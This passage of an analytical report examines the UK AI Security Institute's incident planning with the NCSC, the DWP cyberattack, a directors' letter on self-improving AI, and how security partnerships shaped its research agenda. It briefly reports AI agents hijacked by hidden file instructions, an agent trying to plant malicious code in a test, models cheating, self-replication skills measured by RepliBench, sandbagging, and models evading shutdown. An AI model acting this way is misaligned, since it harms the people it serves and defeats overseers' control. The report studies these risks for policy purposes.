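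To find out why the agent did it, AISI could then give the same model the same instructions in a sealed test network and see whether it repeated the behaviour. If it did, every customer using that model for similar work might be at risk, and the developer would need to act quickly. If the model behaved normally, an attacker might have hijacked the original agent with instructions hidden in a file, and the NCSC would again be looking for a human culprit.

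The developer may hold the best evidence, because it can search its logs for other agents doing the same thing. It can also suspend the model. AISI cannot compel it to do either, and suspension would not work for an open-weight model. A useful plan would settle these matters in advance, including whom to call at each developer outside working hours and who decides whether to ask for a suspension.

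Acting quickly would be the hardest part. AISI could stop its July incident quickly because it controlled the machines and knew that agents were running on them. The supplier in this case would have neither advantage.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

While the planning was still under way, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, took its online services down on Thursday 26 November after a cyber incident. *DWP cyber attack* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the department was working closely with the NCSC. On the Saturday, DWP confirmed that the attack was deliberate (AsiaOne, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, 2026).

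On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. He then went further, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Downing Street was more cautious, stating only that the evidence "suggested" AI had enabled it. Online services were still down the next day, though payments continued.

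The cautious version is easier to defend, because criminals have used fast automated tools for years without frontier AI. Speed alone therefore proves little, and the government has not described what else it saw. It also hasn't said whether people used AI to help them or an agent carried out the attack itself. An agent acting on its own would be the kind of incident AISI and the NCSC were preparing for, while a criminal using a chatbot to write code would be closer to the NCSC's everyday work.

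Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause and asked DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid review of cyber defences across government. The government has not announced a role for AISI in any of these inquiries. The institute could help investigators judge whether a current model was capable of the attack, but the NCSC was the natural body for DWP to call first.

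The attack also exposed a gap in the bill, whose new rules would not automatically cover government services such as DWP's. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises an amendment that would commit the government to review whether the rules should cover these services.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

Burnham raised a different warning at the same hearing. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written him a four-page letter dated the previous day, and he had asked them to publish it. The letter was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better successor, which then does the same. People could have less to do at each stage, until development continued with little or no human involvement.

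De Zoete and Burnikell were concerned because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They wrote that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems. They therefore believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain".

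The argument depends on whether AI speeds up work on more powerful models much more than it speeds up safety research. If it does, the gap between what AI can do and what people can control will grow. AI might also speed up safety research, since much of that work is writing code and running experiments. But it is harder to check whether a safety method will work on a future system than whether a new model scores better on a test. The directors therefore have good reason to worry, though the outcome is not certain.

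Burnham read their caveat aloud but used stronger language himself. He told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

The NCSC usually warns about hostile states and criminals who use AI to exploit old weaknesses. Individual organisations can act on these warnings. A hospital, for example, can install updates faster. But it can do almost nothing about how an AI company trains its next model, so only developers and governments can address the problem raised in AISI's letter.

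The NCSC and AISI also have different kinds of evidence. The NCSC can count the attacks that victims report and compare them with intelligence about the attackers. Burnham told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI was warning about something that had not yet happened. It can measure the abilities of existing models and test their safeguards, but it cannot observe systems that have not been built yet.

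The two subjects overlap in the work on AI agents. Defenders need to contain a harmful agent whether it is following a criminal's orders or ignoring its owner's. Strong cyber skills also make loss of control more dangerous, because a model that can break into networks might evade people trying to shut it down. AISI's Zero Energy results, published two days after the date of the letter, are therefore relevant to both concerns.

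Burnham chose to discuss the letter and the attack together, which could still confuse people. The attack on DWP is not known to have involved AI escaping anyone's control, and better cyber defences alone would not make self-improving AI safe.

The letter shows how quickly AISI can now reach the Prime Minister. Burnham quoted its conclusions in Parliament the day after it was dated, and the Prime Minister's Office published it that afternoon. The move to the Cabinet Office may have helped, but De Zoete had also advised a previous Prime Minister on AI and would have known how to get a message to No. 10 from any department.

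This closeness also involves AISI in the Prime Minister's diplomacy, which could make it harder for the institute to publish evidence that undermines his position. Burnham used the letter to support his plans for the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement whose core principle is human control over AI. He wants to make it a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

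### A cabinet committee, new money and a delayed plan

Burnham announced at the hearing that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI to take advantage of the technology's opportunities while managing it safely. The committee could be important for incident planning, because AISI, the NCSC and DCMS answer to different ministers and someone has to settle disagreements between them. The Prime Minister's Office did not publish the committee's membership or explain how it would work with the AI Taskforce.

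The Budget also provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, which the government describes as an addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The government has not divided the £500 million between these purposes, so most could go to cyber defence and relatively little to AISI. It is also unclear whether the total includes the £120 million for AISI that the Treasury announced in October.

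The National Cyber Action Plan, the government's strategy for protecting the wider economy from hackers, may give more detail. GC3 ran its pilot under the Government Cyber Action Plan, a separate plan that covers the public sector. Martin (2026) reports in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the government originally meant to publish the national plan by the end of 2025. Ministers postponed a launch in July when Starmer resigned, and officials then missed a target of mid-November.

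Shortly before the attack on DWP, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee warned in a report that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign cyber-attacks. A government spokesperson would not discuss the plan's timing but told Martin that ministers remained committed to publishing it. The repeated delays make the committee's criticism harder to dismiss, although the pilots show that some practical work continued without the plan.

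On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office said the plan would be published on 9 December. Three days later, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) promised it only "later this month". It revealed one of the plan's measures, a ban on ransom payments by schools, councils and hospitals when criminals lock their data. The plan had not appeared by 5 December, and ministers had not said whether it would give AISI a formal role in responding to incidents.

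## How far the ties shaped the research agenda

By late 2026 AISI was planning for AI incidents with the NCSC while its directors warned the Prime Minister about AI that improves itself. Incident planning fits a security agency's interests, and self-improving AI goes well beyond them. AISI's published priorities show which subjects it added, kept and dropped as its security ties grew, but seldom who asked for a change.

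### Priorities since 2023

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* came out in May 2025, three months after the renaming. It covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It also sets out research on safeguards, control and alignment. Control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it has the wrong aims, for example by having another model monitor it, while alignment means giving the system the right aims.

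In June 2026 AISI still called this its most recent agenda on its website, so evidence of later priorities has to come from the website and job advertisements. In June AISI gave seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. By November its home page summarised its technical work as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to "national security and public safety", and advancing solutions such as safeguards, alignment and control.

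| Subject | 2023 to early 2024 | May 2025 agenda | December 2025 trends report | 2026 website and adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, without details | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
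| Effects of widespread AI use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expanded |
| Alignment and control methods | No separate heading | Yes | Partly | Yes | Added |
| Crime, such as fraud | No separate heading | Yes | No | Not listed | Added |
| Bias | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped |

The trends report presents test results, so AISI had not necessarily dropped a subject that is missing from it. For example, the report has no chapter on crime, but two months later AISI published its method for measuring AI's usefulness in fraud.

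Bias is the only subject that clearly disappeared from AISI's research agenda. AISI called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025", although its 2024 plans already included the effects of AI on society. The new programme covers overreliance on AI, unstable markets in which many AI agents interact, and changes in the labour market. AISI therefore broadened its social research a few months after ministers excluded bias from it.

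### A count of AISI's posts

AISI's blog is a rough measure of what it chose to publicise. The blog's own list and a third-party copy, which supplies missing dates and a few older posts, together contain 104 posts from September 2023 to 26 October 2026.

The count below includes each post once, under the main subject of its title and summary. The "organisation" category covers news of partnerships, grants, events and staff, as well as progress reports and overviews of several subjects.

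| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack and defence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Crime | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of control, including alignment | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| People and society | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Testing methods and tools | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Organisation and overviews | 3 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
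| Total | 3 | 24 | 36 | 41 |

Cyber posts rose from one in 2025 to nine in 2026. Excluding organisational posts, their share rose from 4% to 27%. But posts about safeguards fell from six to one, so the four misuse subjects together (cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and crime) rose only from 35% to 39%. Loss of control stayed at 27%, and people and society at about 12%.

These shares depend on debatable choices about how to classify posts. Four of the nine posts on loss of control in 2026 came out of cyber tests, including two about the July incident and one about models that cheated. Counting those four as cyber would give cyber 13 posts and loss of control five. Both announcements of funding from the Alignment Project count as organisation, which understates AISI's interest in alignment.

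The posts also differ greatly in the work behind them, and many papers never get a post. For instance, AISI's research page lists an alignment paper from 30 May 2026 that has no blog post. Secret work does not appear at all. Only three posts in three years deal mainly with chemistry and biology, yet the chemistry and biology team has the strictest vetting rules and plans to work more closely with the security services.

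The count is therefore good evidence that AISI still publishes widely, but poor evidence of how it divides its staff and money.

### Research beyond a narrow view of security

Some of AISI's public work has little obvious value to an intelligence agency. Its trends report describes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year and 4% did so daily. AISI also studied an online forum for users of AI companions and found that one service outage produced more than 30 times the usual number of posts. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. People who post during an outage are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users are, so the posts are evidence that dependence exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

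Persuasion is closer to a security subject, because a hostile state could use a persuasive model to influence an election. AISI measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked to a model. Larger models changed people's minds more, but training a model to persuade made a bigger difference than size did. Small open models trained this way could rival much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

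A second study was more reassuring. Among British chatbot users, 32% had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. AISI then ran randomised trials comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Both increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation, by almost the same amount. AISI would have had little reason to give this result such prominence if it wanted only to make the security threat look serious.

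In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers five languages in both text and speech, and uses the kinds of questions that real users put to chatbots. The subject has some bearing on fraud, since a criminal might want a chatbot to pass as a person. But AISI's interest in it goes back at least to September 2024, before the renaming, when it published a survey of more than a thousand people in which most British respondents wanted AI to disclose that it was not human.

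In early June 2026, near the end of Beaumont's term as director, AISI was still recruiting for its Human Influence team, which studies when, why and how AI systems influence people's attitudes. It was also recruiting for its Model Transparency team, whose *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement describes work on whether people can still understand and oversee what models do.

Alignment is the hardest subject to explain as a service to GCHQ. AISI's alignment researchers began with how to make AI systems honest even when those systems become much more capable than people. Developers usually train a model by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This method fails when a question is too hard for people to tell a true answer from a convincing false one.

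One possible solution is debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each points out flaws in the other's case, and a person judges the result. Training rewards the winner, so if a lie is harder to defend than the truth, the systems should learn to be honest.

A known weakness of the debate method is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument with a flaw that its honest opponent would need exponentially longer to find. If each extra step doubled the search, for example, 30 extra steps would make it about a billion times longer. AISI wanted to find debate rules that prevent this.

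AISI also sought what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training converges (settles on a stable result). Such a proof is useful only if training does converge, so AISI planned mathematical work and experiments to check whether it does. GCHQ employs many mathematicians who could probably contribute, but the work addresses systems that do not yet exist and offers little help against today's hackers.

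Other research falls between security and loss of control. AISI's RepliBench tests skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. Criminals could use some of the same skills, but AISI's main concern here is a model acting on its own. On 11 of the RepliBench tasks, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves on those computers and staying there.

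AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that concealed its sandbagging well.

### Why the priorities changed

AISI says in its research agenda that it adjusted its programme to changes in AI's abilities and risks, and to "government and international priorities". It also expected to revise its list of risks using advice from governments, society and national security bodies. It therefore acknowledges that security partners, among others, have a say in the agenda.

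Ministers decided to remove bias from the institute's research agenda, as the February 2025 press release documents. Kyle's stated reason was that other parts of DSIT dealt with the subject. No title or summary on AISI's blog mentions bias in any year, so the founders may have cared about it less than their early work suggested. There is no public evidence that GCHQ, the NCSC or Dstl asked for the removal.

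The US government's change of tone could also have influenced ministers. On 11 February 2025, the American Vice-President, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Kyle renamed AISI three days later. That June, the US government removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name.

Britain had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington, since AISI relies on access to American models. But the British government must have begun preparing its announcement before Vance spoke, and no public document connects the announcement to his speech. American pressure more plausibly explains the new name and the exclusion of bias than the rest of the agenda. AISI announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 and set up a team on AI's social effects, and neither suggests that it was trying to avoid talk of safety.

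**Crime.** Ministers announced the criminal misuse team, and the Home Office had a direct interest in its work. According to the agenda, AISI worked with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security partners to identify how criminals might use AI. Government partners also helped it write questions asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement. AISI put many versions of these questions to different models and measured how often they gave substantial help. Other public bodies clearly shaped this research, but the main one was the Home Office rather than GCHQ or Dstl.

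The security partners' influence on AISI's cyber research is documented. AISI works with the NCSC and LASR to identify attacks in which AI could cause significant harm. It then decides which abilities a model would need for each attack and builds tests for them. The NCSC's view of which attacks are more realistic can therefore influence a test long before AISI gives it to a model. The NCSC's advice on the later cyber ranges is further evidence of its influence.

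That better explains how AISI designs some of its tests than why its cyber research grew. AISI had chosen cyber as a research subject by early 2024, before the government announced any formal partnership. Of the nine cyber posts in 2026, six came after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, seven measure what models can do, and only one mentions the NCSC in its title or summary. Models had suddenly become much better at hacking, and AISI would have had to respond even without the NCSC.

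**Alignment and control.** AISI said it was putting more effort into solutions because models were becoming more capable. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned that the gap was growing fast, both for deliberate misuse and for the danger that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems. The founding paper had also made loss of control a priority.

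The interests of AISI's scientists probably shaped the agenda too. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, was lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a safety method. In May 2025, AISI's alignment team argued that no known technical remedy would be reliable for AI more advanced than artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks). Security partners had more to offer on control, where AISI wanted to learn from methods that organisations use against untrustworthy staff and sought help from security specialists inside and outside the institute.

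AISI said in July 2025 that it had set up its Societal Resilience team because of the risks from widespread use of AI, which ranged from staff relying on wrong answers to attackers exploiting weaknesses in AI systems. The team was to advise government and suggest measures for regulators, researchers and communities of users. Ministers influenced some of the later work, including a study of AI and productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. AISI's agenda does not name a security partner for this team or the one on human influence.

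**Chemistry and biology.** AISI's published agenda leaves out its work on dual-use science, apart from a one-sentence definition. It is impossible to establish from public documents whether or why this research changed, or how much Dstl influenced it.

### The case that the ties narrowed the agenda

AISI favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. This makes sense for an institute with limited staff, but it makes AISI less likely to study harms that are individually small but affect many people, such as AI systems unfairly rejecting job applicants. In its trends report, AISI also set aside the more "diffuse" economic and environmental effects of AI in favour of social effects closely linked to models' growing abilities.

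AISI could also narrow its research without dropping any subject. For example, it could keep a small team on emotional dependence while giving most new posts and computing power to research on cyber-attacks and weapons. A reader could not tell this from its agenda or list of publications.

Secrecy adds to the problem, since AISI wrote in its agenda that it could not publish the full scope of its "methods and research objectives". Outsiders therefore do not know everything AISI is studying, which is a more basic gap than being unable to repeat a test because its methods are secret. In December 2025, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

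In AISI's 2023 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised more openness, arguing that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI. AISI can justify keeping weapons-related tests secret, but the public then has to trust officials to judge whether the institute is studying the right things.

Security partners are also among the main recipients of AISI's findings. The agenda lists them, along with other parts of the British and American governments, as a focus of AISI's work to keep officials informed. Researchers pay attention to questions from people who use their results, so partners have another indirect way to influence the agenda.

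Some outside observers see such a change. Hersey, for example, read Beaumont's appointment as a move away from safety. Khlaaf objected to the partnership with Dstl mainly over military uses. Neither produced evidence that a security body had chosen or vetoed any of AISI's research topics.

### The case that they did not

AISI expanded its research on loss of control, which would have been an obvious subject to cut if security partners had taken over the agenda. The intelligence analysts of 2023 did not rank it among the most significant risks up to 2025, and research on it may take years to be useful. In the public count, loss of control takes up as large a share of posts in 2026 as in 2025, even as cyber grew.

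The Red Team's posts follow the same pattern. Six of the seven posts AISI tagged with the team's name in 2025 dealt with safeguards against human misuse, while five of the six in 2026 dealt with models that misbehave or with the systems that monitor them. The team still studies misuse. In September AISI sought researchers to attack models' safeguards, but it described the wider goal as protection from both "bad actors" and misaligned AI.

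In August 2026 the AI Security Institute also invited specialists to propose ways of controlling and investigating AI agents more than a year in the future. It specifically wanted people whose ideas did not fit its current agenda.

Concern about loss of control has also reached the top of government. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about it in November, and the Prime Minister's Office published Burnham's call for people to always keep control over AI. Ties to GCHQ have evidently not stopped AISI's leaders from pressing a concern that began largely with AI researchers.

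The letter is weaker evidence about where AISI spends its money, because leaders can warn about a danger while most of their staff work on something else. Loss of control has also become a security concern. After an AI agent tried to plant malicious code during one of AISI's tests, the NCSC had good reason to care about agents that act without permission. AISI and its partners may now agree on more of the agenda because the threats have converged, rather than because one side persuaded the other.

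AISI's leaders have described its agenda differently. Hogarth insisted when the institute was renamed that it had focused on security from the start. Beaumont wrote at the end of 2025 that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated" during the year. Both could be right if AISI always cared about severe risks but earlier had more room for other subjects. The founding paper supports Hogarth on national security, though it also gives societal impacts a prominent place.

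The evidence suggests that security partners changed the research agenda to a limited extent. The NCSC influenced how AISI studies cyber-attacks, and Dstl may have influenced how it studies chemistry and biology. Ministers made the clearest cut to the agenda, while advances in AI explain most of its growth. It is unclear how much secret work AISI has added, or whether that work displaced other research.

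Parliament could find out more than outside researchers can, but no committee appears to have published findings on how far these ties shaped AISI's research agenda. In September 2026 the science and business committees were still asking for an update and a meeting. Public debate has focused instead on the institute's powers. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. A regulator would have to explain its priorities in public far more fully than AISI does now, regardless of who had helped to set them.
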